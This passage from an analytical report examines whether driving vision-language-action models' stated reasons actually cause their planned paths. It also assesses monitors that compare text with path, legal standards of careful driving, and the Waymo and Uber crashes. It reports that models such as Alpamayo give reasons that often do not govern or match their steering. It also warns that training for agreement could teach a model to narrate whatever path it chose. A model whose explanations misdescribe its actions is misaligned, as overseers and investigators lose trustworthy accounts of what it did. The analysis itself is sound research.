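Here d₁ is the distance between the car's positions on the two paths at the first moment of the plan, d₂ the distance at the second, and so on. If changing the meaning of the reasons barely moves the path, the reasons probably had little influence on it.

The measure can be small even when the original plan swerves around the load and the new plan hits it. Suppose the original plan shifts the car 1.5 m in 1.1 s, holds it there for 0.4 s and brings it back over two seconds, while the new plan goes straight into the load. Over a 6.4 s plan, the average displacement is only 0.46 m. If the new plan instead keeps the swerve but brakes gently at 1 m/s² throughout, the average displacement is about 7 m.

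*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, by a team at KAIST in South Korea, applied the test to four models. The researchers used 799 scenes from the DriveLM data set and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, with three random starts for each. They deleted the reasons, replaced them with dots, had a language model rewrite the decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negated the decision, or inserted one from another scene.

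Models can also react to a change in wording alone, so the team reworded each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the rewording. For comparison, it measured how far the path moved when the cameras went blank. The table gives the average displacement in metres for three of the edits and for the blank cameras.

| Model and data | Reasons deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
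|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | less than 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Reversing the recommended manoeuvre moved ORION's path no further than paraphrasing the text did. Changes in meaning did affect Alpamayo 1.5. Each of the three edits that changed the decision moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did.

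Alpamayo 1.5 also drove almost the same with no reasons at all, which is consistent with its response to false ones. If the images and the text both indicate a left turn, the model can still make the turn from the images when the text is deleted. False text conflicts with the images, so its influence becomes visible. In normal driving, the text probably adds little to what the decoder already gets from the scene.

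The result shows that changing the words can move the path, and that the images matter much more. But the 19 per cent isn't the text's share of the steering, because blanking the cameras is an extreme change that may alter the car's speed a great deal, and speed dominates the average displacement.

Chembu and colleagues, of Fastcode AI, Renesas and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, got a different result for the same model. They gave each of four models five contradictory sets of reasons for a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. In one set, the signal had turned red and the car had to brake at once. Others called for a left or right turn. Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path every time. So did OpenREAD, the other driving model, as long as it had the camera images. OpenREAD's paths varied when the researchers hid the images, and varied more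 when they also hid the car's recent motion. The other two models were general-purpose, and their paths broke down without the images.

This is much weaker evidence than the KAIST study, because it covers one scene and describes the paths instead of measuring them. Both results could be right, since an average of 0.64 m could come from large changes in some scenes and none in many others. Driving straight through a green light may be a case where the images already make the right path clear.

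It is harder to explain why Alpamayo 1.5 ignored the reasons even when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's motion, leaving it with little but the text. Its decoder may ignore text in such a scene, or the inserted words may not have reached the decoder as the researchers intended. The KAIST team checked its procedure by feeding each model's unedited reasons back in before trying the edited ones.

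A further study, *VLADriveBench*, supports KAIST's ranking of the models. Yu and colleagues tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in a simulator and report that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons shaped its actions, while ORION's merely accompanied them. On balance, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons probably have some influence on its path, but not enough to assume that they produced a particular turn.

### Do the words match the path?

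A simpler check is whether the car moves as the model's text describes. The KAIST team took every scene in which a model stated that it would move left or right and looked at which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM. Alpamayo 1.5 matched in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo 1 in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

The shape of the road may explain part of those two figures. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan was to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading, but the lane also curved right. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it, which matches the stated plan. If the KAIST team measured sideways position without allowing for the curve of the road, it would have counted this case as a contradiction.

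The problem affects small movements most. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 m apart at the median, which suggests they were turns at junctions, where a bend in the lane matters less. A 1.5 m swerve around a load on a curved motorway could easily be counted as a move in the wrong direction.

Yu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, judged by hand whether the text matched the path. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator and first checked whether each text described the scene correctly, recommended a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Fifty texts failed, 43 of them because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Reasons for following the vehicle in front passed in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes passed in only 16 of 42. The path matched the text in 74 of the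 100 pairs whose text passed.

The 74 per cent figure is probably a better estimate of agreement than KAIST's 46 per cent, because the annotators could see the road. But it covers every kind of manoeuvre, including the easy ones, and leaves out the unsound texts. One person labelled most of the pairs, and the researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rate in ordinary traffic may be quite different.

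In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) asked whether better driving goes with better reasons. The paper distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful. An annotator compared the reasons Alpamayo gave before and after reinforcement learning in 200 samples, judging whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version of the model had planned the more accurate path.

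Reinforcement learning often improved the path even where the reasons had stayed the same or become worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the annotator judged the new reasons better, but the researchers call the connection inconclusive. NVIDIA's 12 per cent improvement is therefore also limited evidence that a model uses its reasons when it steers. Training with reasons may instead improve the model's perception of the scene.

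Pavone works at NVIDIA and is one of the many co-authors of *Alpamayo-R1*, so this study is partly an assessment of Alpamayo by one of its makers. That makes its unflattering result more credible. The other three studies list no NVIDIA authors, although Yu and colleagues depended on NVIDIA's simulator as well as its model.

### Agreement without causation

The model's text and its planned path can agree in every case without either causing the other, because both come from the same images. An image of a load in the lane may lead the language model to write "steer left" and separately lead the decoder to plan a shift to the left. This agreement is called consistency. Saying that the text caused the path is a stronger claim, because it means that a different text would have led to a different path.

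Yu and colleagues cite a test in which two other researchers disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1. Its path moved 5.3 times further in cases where its stated reasons changed than in cases where they didn't. People could easily mistake this correlation for proof that the new reasons moved the path. The disturbed input reached both the part of the model that writes the reasons and the part that plans the path, and a disturbance severe enough to change the text would probably change the path as well.

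In the fallen-load example, suppose two networks both produced the sentence "Steer left to avoid the fallen load, leaving room for the motorcyclist" and turned the wheel 20 degrees. Engineers then rerun each network with edited text or images. The results are hypothetical.

| Test on the recorded scene | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 20° left | 20° left |
| Same meaning in different words | 20° left | 20° left |
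| "Stay in lane, since the road ahead is clear" | 20° left | 2° left |
| "Steer right to avoid the fallen load" | 20° left | 15° right |
| Original sentence, load removed from the images | 0° | 17° left |

On the day of the near-miss, both networks produced a sensible reason and steered accordingly, so nobody could have told them apart. But network A's stated reason had no effect on its steering, while network B's largely determined it.

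Network B gives the better explanation, but it isn't clearly the better driver. In the last row it swerves towards the motorcyclist because its text mentions a load that isn't there. Alpamayo 1.5 misdescribed the scene in 43 of Yu and colleagues' 150 cases, and a car that strictly followed its own text would have acted on mistakes like those. A decoder that also uses the images can ignore some of these mistakes, but the text then becomes a poorer guide to the path.

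Network A's sentence may still be partly true. Removing the load cancelled the turn, so the load did cause the swerve, as the sentence states. A text can name the right cause even if it plays no part in the steering. Editing the text is therefore a stricter test than some investigations need. An investigator who only wants to know whether the load mattered can test this directly by removing the load from the images and letting the model write new reasons.

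The same test shows that the rest of the sentence, "leaving room for the motorcyclist", was false as a reason, even though the car did leave him 10 cm. In the earlier replays, removing him left the angle at 20 degrees. That phrase is the one most likely to reassure him, or to persuade an insurer that the car had taken him into account. Investigators would therefore have to test every cause a sentence names, because one can be right and another wrong.

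The KAIST team ran such tests on three of the models, including both versions of Alpamayo. When the team erased an object mentioned in a model's stated reasons, the new reasons no longer mentioned it, but the path did not always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original output described nudging right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the edit, the output described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet the path stayed roughly the same. The team gives examples of such failures but does not report how often they occurred.

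### Training for better reasons

Foutter and colleagues propose a remedy, a second model called Pinocchio that checks the reasons during training. Their own driving model writes its reasons in a fixed order: a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "yield" or "keep lane". Pinocchio then judges whether

1. the description fits the images,
2. the justification follows from the description,
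3. the decision follows from the justification,
4. the path carries out the decision, and
5. the path also fits the justification.

Training rewards the driving model for passing these checks as well as for an accurate path. The fifth check catches cases that the fourth would miss. For example, the model's text might give reasons to brake hard but conclude only "keep lane", while the path keeps the lane at full speed.

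Pinocchio learned from labels assigned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. On 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of judgements, depending on the check. The researchers trained several versions of their driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 from Germany. Training with Pinocchio raised the share of outputs that passed all five checks to 61 per cent, from 43 per cent after training on path accuracy alone. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 m to 4.32 m. With a simpler method, which used a general-purpose model to compare the reasons with an expert's, 58 per cent of outputs passed all five checks.

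Gemini both provided the labels and judged the final results, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. The researchers also tested rare dangers, using an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both text and path in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as 1.6 times as good, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. Both models nearly always failed, and none of the models had trained on generated images, so the comparison is weak evidence of which would cope better with a real load on the road.

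Even a perfect score would show only consistency, not that the text caused the path. Foutter and colleagues prove that reasons always pass the five checks if they meet the strictest definition of faithfulness, in which the scene can affect the path only through the text. They add that a model can also pass every check while computing its path without using the text. Their test with added dangers can't settle whether the text caused the path either, because a fire in the image can change the text and the path separately, as the load did in network A.

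The reward for agreement may also make models worse at reasoning about cause and effect. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason 2, answered 71 per cent correctly. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on a Cosmos model, answered 37 per cent correctly, below the 46 per cent expected from guessing. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 percentage points below the general model it was built on.

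Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement ties a model's reasons to typical driving, and that the model can then no longer reason about unusual cases. That would be a serious drawback in a situation like the fallen load. However, they infer this from three models that differ in many other ways, and they didn't retrain any of them with a different reward. They also marked answers wrong when their software couldn't read them, which may have lowered some scores.

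The KAIST results, by contrast, suggest a benefit from reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to changes in the meaning of its stated reasons more consistently than Alpamayo 1 did, and according to the KAIST team, only the newer model, as released, had gone through reinforcement learning. But NVIDIA says Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer language model, so reinforcement learning may not be the only reason for the difference. A fair test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the reward for agreement and one without, and then edit the reasons each gave.

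### Disagreement as a warning

A defender of stated reasons could accept all of this and reply that the text can be useful without causing the path. If the text is "keep lane" and the path crosses the line, at least one of them is probably wrong. Engineers use redundant sensors in the same way. Two thermometers that disagree reveal a fault, even though neither affects the other.

Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. Among their 100 sound texts, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it. They also built software that compares the path and the text automatically. The most successful version described the path relative to the lane and used Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, to judge whether the path fitted the text. It caught 21 of the 26 contradictions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matches.

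As a safety alarm it was less precise. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, because many contradictions are harmless. The sample of unsafe paths is small, and people had already removed the unsound texts by hand, which a car could not do on the road. The researchers then looked for unsafe paths with sound texts in hazardous scenes and found 15. Ten contradicted the text, but the other five agreed with it, so even a perfect comparison would have missed them.

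Speed is also a problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the large language models in the study, typically took 3.75 s to compare a text with a path. A car at 25 m/s covers 94 m in that time, and the load was 38 m away. A faster model needed about a tenth of a second, but it raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe paths. When the researchers waited for two alarms in a row from a small language model, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58 to 88 per cent, but the share of contradictions caught fell from 88 to 60 per cent.

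Slower checks would still be useful after the event. A developer could compare the text with the path in millions of recorded plans overnight and send the contradictions to engineers for review. False alarms matter less there because they only waste an engineer's time, whereas a false alarm on the road might make the car brake for no reason.

Training a model to make its text agree with its path carries a risk. Comparing the two is a useful check only if they don't share the same faults, as with two thermometers. The model might learn to agree by planning better, or by describing whatever path it has chosen, including a bad one. In the second case, there would be fewer contradictions to detect, but the driving would be no safer. None of the four studies tested whether this happens.

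The fallen-load swerve would probably have passed such a check, because the sentence read "steer left" and the car moved 1.5 m left relative to its lane. Yu and colleagues' software receives the car's motion and the shape of the lane but not the positions of other road users, which they list as a limitation. It could not have checked whether the car left room for the motorcyclist, so it would not have flagged a gap of 10 cm.

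## Judging the manoeuvre against a careful driver

A driving examiner can fail a learner for passing a motorcyclist too closely without knowing what the learner was thinking. Similarly, someone who knows that the car moved 1.5 m sideways and left the rider 10 cm of space can judge the swerve without studying the network. This judgement requires an accurate record of what happened, some idea of what else the car could have done, and a standard of good driving, but it doesn't explain why the network planned that path.

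### The careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to publish principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safer roads overall and for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This part of the Act doesn't define that phrase and, according to the government's legislation website, is not yet in force.

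Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, the criminal offence of careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Dangerous driving means driving far below that standard when the danger would be obvious to such a driver.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of a careful and competent driver either. Most respondents described behaviour instead, which the department grouped under five headings: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems, in which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving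 examiners.

The UN rules use nearly the same words. The draft that became Regulation No. 185, as quoted by the Department for Transport, requires an ADS to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The draft calls this a general concept. At a UN session in March 2026, Japan's representative said the new rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An investigator will therefore probably not find a maximum swerve or a minimum gap in the rules.

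Two of Britain's ten draft principles conflict in the case of the fallen load. Principle 3, on timely action to avoid or minimise harm, favours the swerve, but Principle 7, on consideration towards motorcyclists, counts against passing one with 10 cm to spare. The department says the principles could also help the government assess a collision after a vehicle is on the road. It left out explainability because it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can deal with it better.

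### The reasonable driver in an emergency

In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the defendant took the care a reasonable driver would have taken. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held even a learner to the standard of an experienced driver. A car's maker could therefore not excuse a bad swerve on the grounds that its network was trained on few swerves.

The American sudden-emergency doctrine makes an allowance for choices made under pressure. A court compares a driver who faces an unexpected danger with a reasonable person in the same emergency, who may choose an option that looks wrong afterwards. The allowance doesn't cover drivers who created the emergency themselves, for example by following too closely. Some American courts have stopped giving juries a separate instruction on the doctrine. Colorado's Supreme Court did so in 2013, partly because juries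 applying the ordinary standard already consider what was reasonable in the circumstances.

It is unclear how much of this allowance a self-driving car should get. People need it because they panic and have no time to compare options. A driving computer doesn't panic, and it plans a swerve about as quickly as a gentle bend. Its engineers also chose the reward and the training data months earlier, when they had time to think about motorcyclists. But like a human driver, the car was limited by the 38 m available and by what it had detected, and no amount of planning would have shortened its braking distance.

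### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Courts apply these standards case by case, but engineers need numbers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They meant it as a mathematical version of the duty to take reasonable care. The rules cover only how a car moves, so they apply equally to a neural network and to hand-written software.

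A car following another must keep at least this distance:

safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time, then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that the car behind has to expect from the car in front. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

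Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the full set of rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof, built with theorem-proving software, of the part about following distance. Both proofs hold only while drivers behave as the rules assume. If the car in front brakes harder than B, the car behind may hit it.

The fallen load is stationary, so w is zero and the last term disappears. If the car doesn't accelerate during its delay of 0.3 s, it needs 25 × 0.3 + 25² / (2 × 8) = 46.6 m to stop. It had 38 m, which is 8.6 m too little. The car travels 8.6 m in about a third of a second, so the exact moment the load came into view matters a great deal.

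Suppose the load fell off the truck in view of the car's cameras. If it landed at 25 m/s and slid to a stop at 5 m/s², it travelled 62.5 m along the road, which is more than the car's stopping distance. A car that responded as the load landed could have stopped behind it. If this is what happened and the car had only 38 m left, its software detected the load late, and the swerve was a good recovery from that error.

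The load might instead have been hidden by another vehicle that moved aside at the last moment. RSS covers a very similar case, in which a car swerves and reveals a stationary one. The driver behind may assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead, because otherwise nobody could drive normally on a motorway. He isn't responsible for a crash he can't avoid once the car in front has swerved, but he must avoid it if he can.

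### Whether the motorcyclist ruled out the swerve

That last duty comes from a rule by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues: "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it." The car complied in the sense that it hit nothing, but this doesn't show that the manoeuvre was careful, because a driver who crosses a junction with his eyes closed can also hit nothing.

The formal version judges the manoeuvre by what the car could expect when the manoeuvre began. The planned path must avoid a collision if the other party carries on as before, and the danger must be over by the end of it. The path must also keep sideways acceleration below a set limit and, at the start, keep the required distances from everyone else. The swerve needed 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so a regulator who set the limit at 3 m/s² would have ruled it out even with no motorcyclist present.

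Vehicles travelling side by side must also leave room for each other to drift. The RSS calculation allows for each vehicle accelerating towards the other during its response time before correcting. For a pedestrian standing near the road, the researchers assume a delay of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², so the pedestrian moves 0.25 m during the delay and another 0.25 m while stopping. If the same figures apply to the motorcyclist's sideways movement, he needs 0.5 m.

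The original gap of 1.6 m probably satisfied the rule on side distance, so the car could start to swerve, but the rule would have required it to stop moving towards the rider after shifting by at most 1.1 m. If that was enough to clear the load, the car should have made this smaller swerve. Otherwise it should have braked, even though it would have hit the load at about 42 km/h.

Under these assumptions the 1.5 m shift was wrong, whatever the network had computed, so the motorcyclist has grounds for complaint even if nobody can explain the model. The verdict is harsh on the passengers, though, because RSS counts collisions regardless of how badly each would hurt someone, and so treats hitting a cardboard box the same as hitting a steel beam.

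### Comparing the car with a model driver

Another way to quantify careful driving is to simulate a careful driver. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes guidance on identifying which crashes a competent driver could have prevented. In one of its models, the driver takes 0.4 s to recognise a risk, another 0.75 s to begin braking, and then 0.6 s to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The model covers situations where another vehicle cuts in, or where the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane or slows down.

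The simulated careful driver travels 28.75 m before touching the brake and hits the fallen load at about 87 km/h. The crash was therefore unpreventable by this test, and a self-driving car that hit the load would not have fallen short of the standard. But the simulated driver only brakes, so the test can't establish whether a careful person would have swerved, or how much room that person would have left the rider.

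Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, developed a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the scene departs from what a driver would expect, so it responds sooner to a car that plainly isn't stopping than to one that slows ambiguously.

In 2022 Waymo's researchers reported simulations of 16 fatal crashes in Arizona, in which either their own system or NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent, a difference of two crashes. Waymo built both. The comparison is still demanding, because few real drivers are always as attentive as the driver NIEON represents.

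The fallen load is 38 m away and the swerve takes 27.4 m, so a human driver would have to respond within 0.42 s to complete the same swerve. Hardly anyone responds that fast to something unexpected, so the car would compare well with any realistic model of an attentive driver at avoiding the load. This comparison would not show whether the car should have come so close to the motorcyclist.

### The child in Santa Monica

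Waymo publicly defended one of its cars with such a comparison. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8.30 am. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly from behind a stopped SUV into the Waymo car's path. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presented the difference as proof of a safety benefit. The post didn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON.

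Outsiders can partly check the claim with arithmetic. If the car and the human both braked at 8 m/s², the gap between impact speeds of 6 and 14 mph corresponds to 2 m of braking, so the human would have started to brake about 0.26 s after the car did. That delay is plausible, but it is a small margin for the comparison to depend on. If the human responded a tenth of a second sooner than the model assumes, the impact speed would drop from 14 mph to just under 12.

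The post gives no distance, response time or braking rate, so nobody outside the company could reproduce the 14 mph figure from it. Peer reviewers can check that the model matches human behaviour in published data, but they haven't checked where the company placed the SUV or when it judged the child to be visible.

A bigger problem is that "in this same situation" means the simulated human starts at 17 mph, beside the same queue of cars. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Suppose she was driving at 12 mph, first saw the girl at the same distance, and responded as slowly as Waymo's modelled human. Braking at 8 m/s², she would have stopped before reaching the girl as long as that response time was more than about 0.3 s, as a human's almost certainly would be. The comparison can therefore be correct and still leave out the most important choice,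 which was the car's speed before the girl appeared.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating that earlier choice. It opened the case on 28 January with its *ODI Resume* (2026), and is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, whether it kept to speed limits, and how it responded after the impact.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account published in March, confirms the 17 mph figure and draws on video from the school and the car. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the girl was crossing only about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The NTSB gave no impact speed, so its account can't be used to check Waymo's figure of 6 mph.

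Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably broken the 15 mph limit moments earlier. That follows if the car's speed was steady, but it had recently left a stop sign and turned a corner, so it may still have been speeding up. If it began to brake about 9 m past the end of the 15 mph zone, an acceleration of 0.7 m/s², gentler than most drivers use, would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance. The car's speed log would show whether it broke the limit.

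Neither agency appears to have published a finding on the cause. A later Reuters report, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, published in The Straits Times, mentions both investigations but gives no result from either.

### Who chooses the numbers

RSS would also require the car to approach the school carefully, but how carefully depends on the maximum speed set for pedestrians hidden from view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow that limit to vary with the place, so a regulator could set it higher beside a school to make cars slow down there. Under a higher limit, the car was going too fast when the girl ran out, but under a low one it could not reasonably have been expected to allow for her running.

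The fallen-load verdict is just as sensitive. This table applies the stopping calculation with different assumptions, always at 25 m/s.

| Assumed response and braking | Distance needed to stop | Enough room in 38 m? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s, then 8 m/s² | 46.6 m | No |
| 0.3 s, then 6 m/s² | 59.6 m | No |
| 0.25 s, then 10 m/s² | 37.5 m | Yes |
| Model driver in Regulation No. 157 | 77 m | No |

In the third row, the car could have stopped in its lane, so the swerve put the motorcyclist at risk needlessly. That row's braking figure is optimistic for ordinary tyres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it in one motorway example.

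Part of the choice depends on physical factors that engineers can measure, such as tyre performance and response times. The rest depends on how much caution people want from one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Caution also slows traffic. If RSS assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, everyone would have to leave room for a full stop and traffic would barely flow.

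Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the figures, which seems right, because a maker that picks them after a crash can pick figures that clear it of blame. The same risk applies to model drivers. Britain's draft principles usefully say that data from human drivers should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A model fitted to American drivers would need checking before anyone used it to justify a swerve on a British motorway.

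### Whether better sensors should mean a higher standard

A car that watches in every direction and responds in 0.3 s can do things that no careful human can. If the law requires only human performance, much of that advantage is optional. The model driver in Regulation No. 157 takes 1.15 s to begin braking, so the car could delay its response to the load by 0.85 s and still be as quick as the model driver, though most people would call that delay a defect.

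The British government nevertheless proposes to hold self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and no higher. The Department for Transport argues that this standard is already above that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted, and that nobody has defined a higher one that could be measured. A higher standard would also exceed the international one and might delay vehicles that would prevent crashes. When the previous government consulted on the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

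These are decent reasons for a modest standard when a vehicle is first authorised. They are weaker when an investigator is judging a particular manoeuvre and knows what this car could see and do. American negligence law already treats a person's above-average skill as one of the circumstances, and RSS allows shorter response times and harder braking for robots than for people. Makers might avoid better sensors if each improvement raised the standard for their own cars alone. Regulators could reduce that risk by setting one set of machine figures for every maker and raising them as the technology improves.

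### A right turn for the wrong reason

If the motorcyclist had been 3 m away instead of 1.6 m, the same swerve would have left him 1.5 m of space and would probably have passed every test described above. Yet the replays showed that this network shifts the car 1.5 m wherever the rider is. If riders in the next lane were spread evenly between 1 m and 3 m from the car, the car would hit one in four of them.

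Judging one manoeuvre cannot show what the car would have done if the rider had been somewhere else. It would also miss causal confusion, such as the car swerving because of the truck's brake lights instead of the load.

Engineers could catch the fault by making more judgements, without examining the inside of the network. They could simulate the load with riders in a hundred positions and apply the side-distance rule to each. But they would have to think of varying the rider's position, and they could vary thousands of other things, such as the light, the truck and the shape of the load. Finding out what the steering depended on shows them which of these are worth testing first.

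Fleet statistics have the same limitation. According to Waymo figures cited by the Department for Transport, the company's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes with motorcyclists than human drivers would have had. If that holds up, it is a good reason to allow such cars on the road, but we can learn little from it about a rare swerve around a load. A rider who was nearly hit can still fairly ask whether the next car will do the same.

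## What investigators could explain in real crashes

A motorcyclist who asks whether the next car will do the same needs to know what the steering depended on. Investigators have come close to explaining this for two crashes of self-driving cars, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023. Both cars ran modular software, whose intermediate results a person could read. In crashes where an end-to-end model may have been steering, the public accounts mostly deal with the narrower question of whether the software or the driver was in control.

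### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The test operator in the driver's seat spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she had put her phone.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber gave investigators data on the whole 39-minute drive. At their request, it also played back the sensor data from the moments before the crash. The investigators found that the car's recorded motion matched data from Volvo's own control modules. But those modules stored only how the car moved, so the NTSB had to rely on Uber's records for what the software detected and planned.

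Uber's software predicted where an object would go in four steps:

1. It combined data from radar, lidar and cameras and labelled the object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. The label usually determined a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
3. The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, its tracking history, to predict a path.
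4. If the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and started again.

The last step was the most harmful because, each time the label changed, the software lost the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. Working out a pedestrian's speed and direction takes at least two positions. For example, if she is 1.4 m further on after one second, she is walking at 1.4 m/s towards the second position.

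| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
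| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 s the software planned to steer around her to the right. The plan remained valid for two more readings. At 1.2 s the software predicted that the bicycle would be fully in the car's path, so the planned swerve would no longer avoid it. The NTSB could therefore explain a steering decision, in this case the decision to abandon a swerve.

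The software now classed the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when it began. When it ended, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The design did not permit hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 s before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

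According to the NTSB's figures, Uber limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. These limits imply that the car needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s. It was 74 m from the pedestrian 3.9 s before impact, so it could still have stopped if it had begun to brake a little over two seconds before impact. By then the sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

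By the time the one-second delay began, Uber's limits on braking mattered more than the delay itself. The car was then about 22 m from Herzberg. If the software had braked at once within Uber's limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. According to the police, the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard after a response time of 0.2 s would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph.

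Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. There was certainly enough time for that, but the claim was Uber's own. Uber had also made several changes, so the result doesn't isolate the tracking history as the cause.

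Volvo also simulated the crash to find out whether its factory-fitted emergency braking would have helped. Uber's system switched that braking off whenever it was driving. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

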